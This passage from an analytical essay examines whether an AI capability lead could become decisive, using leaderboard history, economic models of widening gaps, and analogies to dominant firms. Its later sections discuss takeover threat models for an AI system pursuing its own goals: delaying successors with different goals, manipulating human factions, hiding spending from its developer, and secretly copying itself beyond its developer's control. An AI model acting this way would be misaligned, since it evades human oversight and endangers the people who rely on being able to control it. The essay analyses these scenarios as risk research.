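| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 |
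| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 84 by 1 September |

The nine completed leads lasted a little over four months on average. But OpenAI was ahead about 80 percent of the time, and the first four times it lost the lead, it regained it within 12 weeks. OpenAI led on every New Year's Day from 2024 to 2026, although a different company led on each 1 September from 2023.

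Some of these changes are too small to be certain. Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but either score could easily be off by 3. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead in an earlier version of Epoch AI's scores. In February 2026, when OpenAI led Epoch's index, a similar index from Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

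Turnover in the top four has been faster than in almost any industry described so far. These are the four companies with the best models on Epoch's index on 1 September of each year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Anthropic (130.0) | OpenAI (150.0) | Anthropic (162.5) |
| Second | OpenAI (129.1) | xAI (146.9) | OpenAI (161.7) |
| Third | Meta (129.0) | Google (145.8) | Moonshot (157.3) |
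| Fourth | Mistral (127.5) | Alibaba (144.8) | Google (157.1) |

Three of the top four companies in 2024 were out of the top four a year later, and two of the top four in 2025 were out the year after. Anthropic fell from first to fifth and then returned to first. The displacement rate was about 60 percent a year, compared with 2.6 percent for the largest US banks in the 2010s. The comparison with banks is loose because this table ranks companies by quality instead of sales, and because fourth and fifth place were never more than 0.7 points apart.

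Even so, only three companies, all American, have held first place. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI.

### How far behind free models are

Several followers, including most of the leading Chinese companies, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months, so open models were not steadily catching up.

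The lag is longer if one asks how long it took for an open-weight model to match a particular record:

| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1, December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |

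The two methods differ because companies release models only every few months. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it scored a little above GPT-5, which was eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. Its lag was therefore between five and eight months.

The gap also depends on the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. A UK government institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to do well on tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

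### Nvidia's position in chips

Nvidia sells most of the chips that companies use to train AI models, and no other chipmaker has overtaken it since ChatGPT came out. It gains from competition between AI companies, because a challenger needs chips as much as the leader does.

Nvidia is protected in much the same way as IBM was in mainframes. Programmers have spent years writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and that software doesn't run directly on other companies' hardware. But IBM had thousands of customers, most of whom could not easily rewrite their programs. A few cloud companies and AI developers buy a large share of AI chips, and they can afford to rewrite their software or design their own hardware. Google trains Gemini on chips it designed. Amazon makes separate chips for training and running models, and Anthropic has committed to buying the training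 chips.

Grogan expects Nvidia to face more competition in chips for running models than in chips for training them, because buyers care more about the cost of each answer. If so, Nvidia could keep its lead in training chips while training becomes a smaller part of the chip market.

### Why the cost of training has not protected the leader

Grogan collects estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, GPT-4 $60–100 million, and GPT-4.5 around $500 million in early 2025. Once a model is trained, its developer can serve more customers at little extra cost, so economies of scale should favour a large leader. Grogan nevertheless argues that high training costs don't protect any developer from competitors, mainly because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for under $6 million.

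That figure is a poor guide to the cost of competing because it leaves out earlier research, failed attempts and the price of the hardware. R1 also scored 3 points below o1 on Epoch's index, although Grogan describes it as equal or better. Estimates of training computation are better evidence that followers can catch up with fewer resources. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro used about a seventh as much computation in training as GPT-5, and it scored almost the same when it came out eight months later. Using more computation doesn't guarantee a better model either. xAI's Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored 3 points lower, although Epoch's very uncertain estimates suggest it used over seven times as much computation.

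Followers benefit from published research, from employees who change jobs and from cheaper computing. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 when a model comes out costs about 43 cents four months later, so a leader can charge a high price for its best model only briefly.

But matching last year's best model is much cheaper than building this year's. Grogan cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. This fits Sutton's theory that rising research budgets limit how many firms can stay near the front.

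Investment from large technology companies has helped several of those firms keep competing. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Google has also invested in Anthropic, although the two compete directly. These investors have less reason to want a single winner, but the AI companies spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The AI companies also compete for a small number of experienced researchers, whom the richest companies can hire away directly or through licence-and-hire deals. Cloud companies may therefore have a more durable advantage than any company that makes models.

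### Whether customers are becoming harder to win over

Google can promote Gemini on Android phones and beside its search results, which probably helps explain why Gemini has so many occasional users. OpenAI had to build its audience without a phone or browser of its own. A chatbot that remembers a person's work and preferences creates the kind of switching cost that Hagiu and Wright describe. People can reduce this cost by using several chatbots, and many apparently do.

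Businesses can often switch between models too. The coding tool Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a hypothetical company that builds a product like this. In the first period, the company adapts an established developer's model for its customers. In the second, it can stay with that model or move to a newcomer's. Its experience makes further work with the established developer's model cheaper but, in the basic version of the analysis, doesn't help with the newcomer's.

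Suppose adapting either model from scratch costs a company $10 million, but experience with the first model has reduced the cost of continuing with it to $4 million. The newcomer's model must then be worth at least $6 million more to the company to justify switching. If half of the saving carries over to other models, adapting the newcomer's model costs $7 million, so it needs to be worth only $3 million more.

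The developer can influence this choice through its fee and through how much technical information and access it makes public. Openness attracts customers but can also make a rival's model easier to adopt. Xu and colleagues find that the best strategy depends on how much customers learn from using the model:

- **Little learning:** be fully open, charge a high fee and let the customer leave later.
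- **More learning:** keep the high fee but restrict openness, so that the customer stays.
- **A great deal of learning:** charge a low fee and allow more openness, because experience will keep the customer anyway.

A low price and generous access can therefore be a way to lock customers in. For the same reason, a law requiring full openness could backfire. The developer might give up on keeping its customers and raise its fee, and customers would then invest less in adapting the model. This result is theoretical, and it can disappear if most of what a customer learns is useful with other models. Because the best model changes often, customers have good reason to build products so that what they learn carries over.

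### Unreleased models and a short record

The capability rankings cover only models that people can use. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Google's 16-day lead that spring probably reflected OpenAI's release schedule, since OpenAI already had an early version of o3, which ended that lead. A company that keeps its best model for its own research could be months ahead while appearing level or even behind. Such a hidden lead matters most in economic models where a lead compounds, because a developer in those models gains from using its best system internally.

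The record is also only four years long, so ChatGPT's unbroken lead in use is weak evidence that its position is entrenched. Even with a 20 percent chance of losing first place each year, it would have had a 41 percent chance of keeping it for all four years. The nine changes at the top of the capability index are more informative, but they all happened while people were still doing most of the AI research.

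## Models of an AI lead that grows or fades

Once AI systems do most AI research, a leader could use its best system to build a better one and pull further ahead. But its rivals could also use AI to copy the leader faster. Nobody has observed such a period from start to finish, so the arguments about it rely on models, and their results depend heavily on how quickly ideas spread in each model.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

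In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a lead of four months to three years could be decisive if AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, because a 30-year lead probably had been decisive since the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo also expected the frontrunner's lead to lengthen, but later found that this part of the argument relied on confusing a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in time.

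A toy model shows the difference. Each project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and the leader's total doubles every year. The leader is then one year ahead, because it had 100 ideas a year ago. If both projects keep all their ideas secret, the follower's total also doubles every year.

Now suppose that 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public. The follower gets those ideas too and makes its own discoveries in proportion to its smaller stock. The gap in ideas then doubles every ten years instead of every year.

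| | Everything secret: lead in ideas | Everything secret: lead in time | 90% public: lead in ideas | 90% public: lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 year | 100 | 1 year |
| After 3 years | 800 | 1 year | 123 | 6 weeks |
| After 6 years | 6,400 | 1 year | 152 | 6 days |

The gap in the number of ideas grows in both cases, but it is a poor measure of the leader's advantage. The leader always has twice as many ideas as the follower under complete secrecy, but only about 1 percent more after six years when ideas are mostly public.

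Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably gain a decisive advantage. In this example, if a company made 30 percent of its discoveries in secret, its one-year lead would shrink to about nine weeks after three years. That might still be enough for a decisive advantage if progress were fast enough.

Even complete secrecy only preserves the leader's two-to-one advantage. The ratio grows only if being ahead gives the leader a higher percentage growth rate than the follower.

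### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when a lead could become a decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower cannot restore the balance. Such an advantage does not require military superiority or any intention to dominate.

The model has two competing economies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. It measures the gaps between them in natural logarithms, so zero means equality, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Three equations describe how the gaps change:

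$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \xi + \rho \Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z - \tau \max(\Delta z - \Delta h, 0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \psi + \mu \Delta y + \lambda_h \Delta h$$

Here Δ*x* is the gap in the quality of technology, Δ*z* the gap in how widely each economy uses AI, Δ*h* the gap in hardware and Δ*y* the gap in income. The other terms are:

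- φ, ξ and ψ: the leader's head start in technology, use and hardware, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades.
- λ*ₓ*, λ*_z* and λ*_h*: the effect of each gap on its own growth. A negative value means that the gap tends to close, for example because the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, half of it disappears in about five years. A positive λ*ₓ* means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster.
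- β: how much the leader learns from using AI. Only AI that has hardware to run on counts, so this term uses the smaller of the gaps in use and hardware.
- ρ: how much better technology increases use.
- τ: how strongly a hardware shortage holds back use.
- μ: how much extra income increases investment in hardware.

Suppose the head start is over and every λ is negative. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when

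$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. The right side is the strength of the forces closing the gaps. If hardware limits the use of AI and investment adjusts quickly, the loop runs through income and hardware instead, and the gaps widen when

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

Sytsma illustrates the model with several settings. These three have no self-reinforcing technology:

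| Setting | Hardware | Widening force | Closing force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | Plentiful | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | Gaps close |
| Development flywheel | Plentiful | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Gaps widen |
| Stable gap | Limited | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.15 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.015 | Gaps close slowly |

The stable-gap setting is close to the boundary. With plentiful hardware, the force widening the gap would be 0.08 and the force closing it only 0.0225, so the leader would pull away. The hardware limit prevents this, and the gaps instead shrink slowly, taking about 32 years to halve. They look stable mainly because the simulation lasts only 20 years.

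In the flywheel setting, the gap still widens when hardware is scarce, because the leader's extra income buys more hardware. The widening force is 0.09, against 0.02 for the narrowing force. The shortage does slow the widening, so the logarithmic gap eventually doubles every four and a half years instead of every year, as it would with plentiful hardware.

### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, using four lengths of head start and both fast and slow investment. In about 21 percent of the runs, the economies converged. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Sytsma also counted the remaining 28 percent as decisive economic advantage because the gaps tended to widen, but in those runs the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

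A longer head start led to very large gaps more often but did not make convergence much rarer. With fast investment, 46 percent of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62 percent after a 24-month one.

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 1,942 (96 percent) of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel of use and learning drove only two. Sytsma concludes that a leader can become dominant without self-reinforcing technology. The simulations support this, but such cases were rare among runs with a gap this large.

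Sytsma also tested two ways a follower could respond after the leader's income reached five times its own. The follower could restrict the leader's access to hardware and slow its research, or limit how widely the leader could sell its AI abroad. The table shows how often the strongest version of each response prevented a 100-fold gap.

| Response | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
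|---|---|---|
| Restrict hardware and research | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Limit foreign sales | 0.8% | 19.3% |

### Why these shares are not probabilities

The most important value in the simulations is λ*ₓ*, which Sytsma drew uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. In this model the gaps always widen when λ*ₓ* is positive, as it is in 62.5 percent of draws, so the choice of range meant that most runs were bound to diverge.

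The results are more useful when split by whether λ*ₓ* was positive. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive value, and 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half converged and only about 5 percent reached a 100-fold gap. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance of self-reinforcing technology would therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent, instead of 51 percent. The 13 percent figure also depends on the ranges for the other values, some of which Sytsma calls speculative.

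The upper limit of 0.50 has a weak basis. Sytsma started with an estimate that software progress is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or growth of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma then assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress would affect the overall quality of technology, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up to itself:

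$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4 - 1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2, and 41 percent of draws would be positive. The calculation also seems to mistake the speed at which the gap would widen for λ*ₓ*, which is supposed to measure how much that speed rises as the gap grows. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good.

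The lower limit may not be low enough. Sytsma based it on how quickly ordinary research loses its value. In the toy model with 90 percent public ideas, the gap closes at a rate equivalent to a λ*ₓ* of about −0.6, twice as fast as the lower limit allows. The range therefore allows for much faster invention but not for copying that speeds up with it.

The low success rate of late intervention also depends on the size of the intervention. The strongest response lowers λ*ₓ* by 0.06, which is enough to make it negative in only 12 percent of the positive draws. The medium and weak responses do so in 8 and 4 percent. In the simulations, the strong, medium and weak responses succeeded in 11.5, 6.2 and 3.0 percent of cases. A follower that slowed the leader's research more, or acted earlier, would presumably do better. Strong restrictions that began early prevented a 100-fold gap in about a quarter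 of the self-reinforcing cases.

Sytsma presents the results as a guide to competitive pressures rather than a forecast. The model assumes that people keep control of AGI and that the strength of each feedback stays constant. It leaves out alliances and most trade, and its main version assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a gap that widens without limit in the model could instead settle at a very large but finite size.

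### Whether technology would reinforce itself

There is little evidence on λ*ₓ*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. It warns that even fully automated research might not be enough, because a shortage of computing power or data could still prevent the acceleration. Such acceleration would widen the leader's advantage only if rivals could not share in it.

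Competition does not automatically make AI progress self-reinforcing. In the basic model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more research effort speeds up progress but does not by itself create a feedback loop. Closed laboratories keep more of any feedback inside one organisation, so secrecy may matter more to a leader than how much it spends.

Among recent language models, developers that trail have tended to catch up instead. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares 12 developers across categories of tasks. For each extra point a developer trailed its best rival, its next release tended to improve by about half a point more. Some of this could be statistical noise, because a developer whose score was low by chance will tend to improve next time. People also still largely directed the research behind these models, so the results cannot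 establish what would happen after AI research is automated.

### A data flywheel among AI companies

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models competing companies and gives the loop between use and learning a larger role than it had in RAND's simulations, where it rarely produced extreme gaps. As in Hagiu and Wright's model, companies learn from the data their customers generate. With the paper's baseline values, a company whose AI is 10 percent more capable than that of three equal rivals would get about 30 percent of the market at equal prices, instead of 25 percent.

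Data also goes out of date as people's questions change. In Zhang and Zhang's simulations, one of four companies starts with 10 percent more data than the others. The outcome depends on how efficiently a company turns use into training data, divided by how quickly the data loses its value. If this ratio is below about 1.5, the early advantage fades and the companies end up with equal shares, but if it is higher, one company takes the whole market. Zhang and Zhang therefore favour making leading companies share feedback data, which would weaken the loop without breaking up any company.

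Nobody knows which side of the threshold real AI companies are on. Zhang and Zhang chose their baseline ratio of 1.2 to be below the threshold rather than measuring it. The threshold of 1.5 rests only on their simulations, because their formula doesn't support it. One term in the formula is the ratio times use, divided by the stock of data. When that stock is steady, new data exactly replaces old data and the term equals one. The ratio then has no effect, and with their baseline values the market would always tip.

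The same model includes a force that works against leaders. Customers compare AI models with the best available, so a company that stops improving loses business even if its product is as good as before. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In one simulation, the market share of a company that stops research falls from 25 percent to almost nothing within three years. They also say that its share falls by about 23 percent a year, which would leave it with around 12 percent, so the size of the effect is unclear. Some decline is plausible, given how often one company has overtaken another in AI capability.

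### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson considers a larger version of the problem in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If all countries grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AGI lets an economy turn its output into more workers, growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

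$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose two economies produce $60 trillion and $40 trillion a year, and *k* is 0.001 when output is in trillions. At first they grow at 6 and 4 percent a year. After ten years they produce $150 trillion and $67 trillion, and after 15 years $600 trillion and $100 trillion. The larger economy's share rises from 60 to 86 percent without any attack on the smaller one. The equation gives infinite output before year 17, so it can describe only a limited period before physical constraints take over.

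Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc would first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable change would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

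Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious objection. Companies in the leading country would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely such effort is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips.

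Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, arguing that invention could speed up 100-fold while rivals' engineers still copied at human speed. Suppose rivals now take two years to copy a product and the leader takes two years to replace it. If AI made invention 100 times faster, the leader would replace its product about every week. A rival whose AI made copying 100 times faster too would still be only one generation behind, but one whose AI made copying only ten times faster would need about ten weeks and fall ten generations behind.

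Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as invention if both sides have similar AI. Kokotajlo accepted this but expected followers to have much worse AI. Their views moved closer, and Davidson called it plausible that a six-month lead during very rapid progress would make copying too slow. They then disagreed about whether the leader would sell its best AI to foreign companies, and how quickly it could build factories and robots before rivals caught up.

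### Could one company do it?

Davidson considers this less likely but still plausible. A company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world combined. Davidson puts the rest of the world's total at roughly $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up would have to double its capital every month to reach $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, Davidson's estimate for the period soon after AGI, it would end the nine months with only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson later judged the faster growth more plausible, because AI might improve far beyond AGI before the nine months began.

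Refusing sales that help rivals would be easier for a company than for a whole country, but the company would still depend on other firms. Davidson points out that ASML, with its monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo expects a company with vastly superior AI to get around this, for example by buying ASML, hacking it or paying its suppliers to switch sides. The company would also have to keep governments from intervening while it built industrial power that it could turn into military power.

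## What carries over from dominant firms to an AI system, and what does not

The companies studied so far sold products to customers and obeyed courts. An early lead in AI could produce three kinds of leader, which resemble those companies to different degrees. A company could own the best model and sell access to it. A state could back such a company with money, secrecy and force. Or an AI system could act for itself, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and tries to gain power to achieve them.

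The table applies the main causes found in firms to each kind of leader. The first four causes kept firms in the lead, and the last four made them lose it.

| Cause | AI company | State-backed project | AI system acting for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Many customers share the cost of training | Taxes can cover the cost | Copying is cheap, but every copy needs computing power |
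| Network effects and switching costs | Moderate, since many people use several chatbots | Allies may adopt its standards | Few, unless people come to depend on it |
| Buying rivals or defaults | Possible within competition law | It can also seize or ban | It needs money, human helpers or theft |
| Legal protection | Patents and contracts | It writes the law, but only at home | None |
| Replacement effect | Applies | Weak, because sales matter less | No sales to lose, but a successor may have other goals |
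| Conflict between divisions | Applies | Applies, between agencies too | Perhaps little, if its copies share goals |
| Leaks and imitation | Applies | Applies, and spies try harder | No staff to hire away, but people can copy the model |
| Platform shift | Applies | Applies | Applies, and its own developer may replace it |

Customer lock-in carries over least to an AI system acting for itself. Google keeps many users because they have never tried Bing, but an AI system with no customers lacks that protection. It could gain some protection if companies let it run their accounts and software for years and then found it hard to replace.

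The replacement effect partly carries over. A company that makes its own product obsolete still collects the profits from the new one, but an AI system that builds a more capable successor gets nothing it wants if the successor has different goals. The AI system may therefore have a stronger reason than any firm to delay innovation.

### An organisation made of copies

Bostrom expected an AI system to avoid much of the inefficiency of large organisations, where employees have aims of their own and some take secrets to competitors. An AI system with "perfectly loyal parts" would have no disgruntled staff for a rival to hire or bribe, so it could grow larger and keep long-term plans secret.

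Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* applies a similar argument to companies. Fixed costs and network effects already favour large firms, but the cost of coordinating people limits their growth. Copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could remove much of that limit. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel expects a firm run by millions of AI copies to preserve and share everything they learn.

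Even perfectly loyal managers would not have solved IBM's problem with personal computers, though, because holding back a new business to protect the old one's reputation can be the most profitable choice. An AI company that serves both banks and hobbyists could face the same conflict, and an AI system would avoid it only if it did not need customers' trust.

The copies may also have different owners. Grace points out that this could happen even if AI were far more capable in total than humanity. AI would then have spread through the economy like earlier technologies, and there might be no single leader to entrench.

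### Whether one project could outgrow the world

Leading projects have often been only a few months to a few years ahead of the next, but Bostrom thought a lead that small could be enough to win if AI improved fast enough. The winner might then form what he called a singleton, "a single global decision-making agency" able to solve all major coordination problems. He thought an AI system would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage this way. For example, a government offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably refuse, but an AI system with different attitudes to risk might accept.

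The economist Robin Hanson has disputed this kind of scenario since 2008, when he debated it with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his description, one AI system and a small team start with resources "tiny on a global scale", find a big innovation in software design and quickly pull ahead (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Hanson thinks this is very unlikely because intelligence is an average of many abilities, and each needs its own improvements. He compares the scenario to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine on hearing that industry is coming, with one blacksmith creating it alone.

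Hanson includes firms in his evidence, arguing in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) that they are already "superintelligences" of a kind and that they improve only slowly. One of his examples in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory tried in the 1960s to speed up its own work with the computer tools it invented. The laboratory produced the mouse but never pulled away from the rest of the industry.

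Hanson's claim about separate abilities has held up poorly, because the AI models released since 2022 have improved at writing, programming and mathematics together. His claim that no project would have such progress to itself has held up better, since the lead in measured capability changed hands nine times between March 2023 and June 2026. The comparison with firms is also weak because a firm cannot copy its best engineer a million times, which may be one of the main reasons firms improve slowly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects more generally to extending past growth trends. It argues that we should predict the effects of AI by working out what AI would do, just as we would work out what the explosion would do to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would end humanity.

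Christiano's argument that technologies usually diffuse is mainly about trade. A technology is worth more when more people use it, and a small group that refuses to sell will do research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimates that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity, which would bring its output to $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's. But a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same output, so the argument gets weaker as AI companies grow.

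Christiano also described an exception. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could see its share rise to 90 percent. The change would have to surprise nearly everyone, because investors and governments who expected it would compete for the same resources beforehand.

### Taking control of something larger

A small group can also take over a larger one without outgrowing it. In the comments on Grace's summary, Joshua Fox gave the example of the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Other commenters answered that the conquests owed much to disease and local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system would find allies too. It might set human factions against each other, or advise one of them, and be in charge when the fighting ended.

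In a milder example from business, Microsoft started as IBM's supplier and took over the PC standard. It captured only a market, and IBM kept its factories and its mainframe business. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's.

### Keeping the technology secret

A leader might also refuse to sell. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and live on investors' money or unlimited government funding. DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Kokotajlo also expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because the institutions that have to keep secrets would still be made up of people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. He put the chance that one project could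 gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, even without a sudden jump in capability.

Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thinks whole economies leak more than single projects do. Funding is a harder problem than leaks. If companies that sell AI double their research budgets every year, a secretive rival that starts with the same budget and never increases it will be spending an eighth as much as they do after three years. A state can avoid this by taxing the growing companies to pay for the secret project. An AI system acting for itself would have the most trouble, because it would also have to hide its spending from its own developer.

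A company can sell the use of its technology widely and still, to some extent, keep the technology itself from rivals. Anyone can use Google's search engine without learning how it ranks pages, and AI companies can similarly sell a model's answers without revealing how the model works.

### Races with no finishing line

Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues against describing AI development as a race, as people who want a state to back an AI project often do. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but electricity, cars and computers hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three. Alexander argues that a country whose AI is two years behind would similarly have slightly worse AI.

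Alexander makes two exceptions. Nuclear weapons were an all-or-nothing technology, because there was no slightly worse version that could destroy half a city. AI would be similar if it improved itself so fast that a six-month lead grew into a vast technological advantage overnight. He considers such rapid improvement unlikely while computing power is scarce.

His examples are a good reason not to treat every new technology as a contest for supremacy, but each covers a single invention. Britain gained so much ground in the Industrial Revolution because it was early to adopt many technologies together. Followers with equally good models also don't necessarily catch up economically. Sytsma distinguishes convergence in AI capabilities from convergence in economic outcomes.

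A short lead can still decide something important. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who doubts that the United States would keep a monopoly on superintelligence, because Chinese companies follow closely and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not last. Roggeveen replies that it mattered a great deal who got the bomb first during the Second World War, though the order mattered less in the Cold War. A short lead in a market is rarely this decisive, because customers can usually leave once a better product arrives.

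Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, in a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that such an AI is possible from the claim that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort. A much stronger country may also fail to impose its will, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

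This objection applies more strongly to a state than to an AI system acting for itself. States usually want to win without doing more moral harm than they can accept, and they want a functioning world afterwards, but an AI system might want neither. Mateusz accepts that such a system could take over or badly destabilise civilisation even if no state could rely on AI to win.

### Market share and the power to coerce

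A company with 90 percent of a market can raise prices and turn away customers, but it cannot arrest its competitors. The power to coerce belongs to governments, and the United States used it against a leading AI company in June 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had led Epoch AI's capability index for three days when the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived on 12 June and covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

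The government feared that people could bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. Anthropic complied, but replied that the method it had seen found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had a private valuation of $965 billion and described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Both models were available to their usual users again by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic said it would give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the government allowed a broad release.

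*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Adam Conner, Center for American Progress) argues that companies now need the government's approval in practice, although officials call the system voluntary. The rules were still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026, Lawfare) noted that outsiders did not know which models the rules covered.

The withdrawal is strong evidence that a government could still overrule a company with a capability lead in 2026. It is weaker evidence about the other two kinds of leader. A state-backed project has no higher authority at home to stop it, so only rival states could. And the order worked because Anthropic controlled the computers that ran the models and chose to obey. A similar order would not stop an AI system that had secretly copied itself to computers its developer did not control.

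Government power could also entrench a leader. Regulators protected AT&T for decades, and Conner warns that a president could approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's. A state-backed leader might be harder to displace than any private monopoly, because a licensing system could block its competitors.

### When technology generations get shorter

Displacement rates for firms are yearly, but many leaders fell because the technology changed. If AI speeds up innovation, more generations of technology will fit into each year. Let *g* be the chance that a leader loses its place in one generation, and *n* the number of generations a year. The yearly displacement rate is then

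$$d = 1 - (1 - g)^n$$

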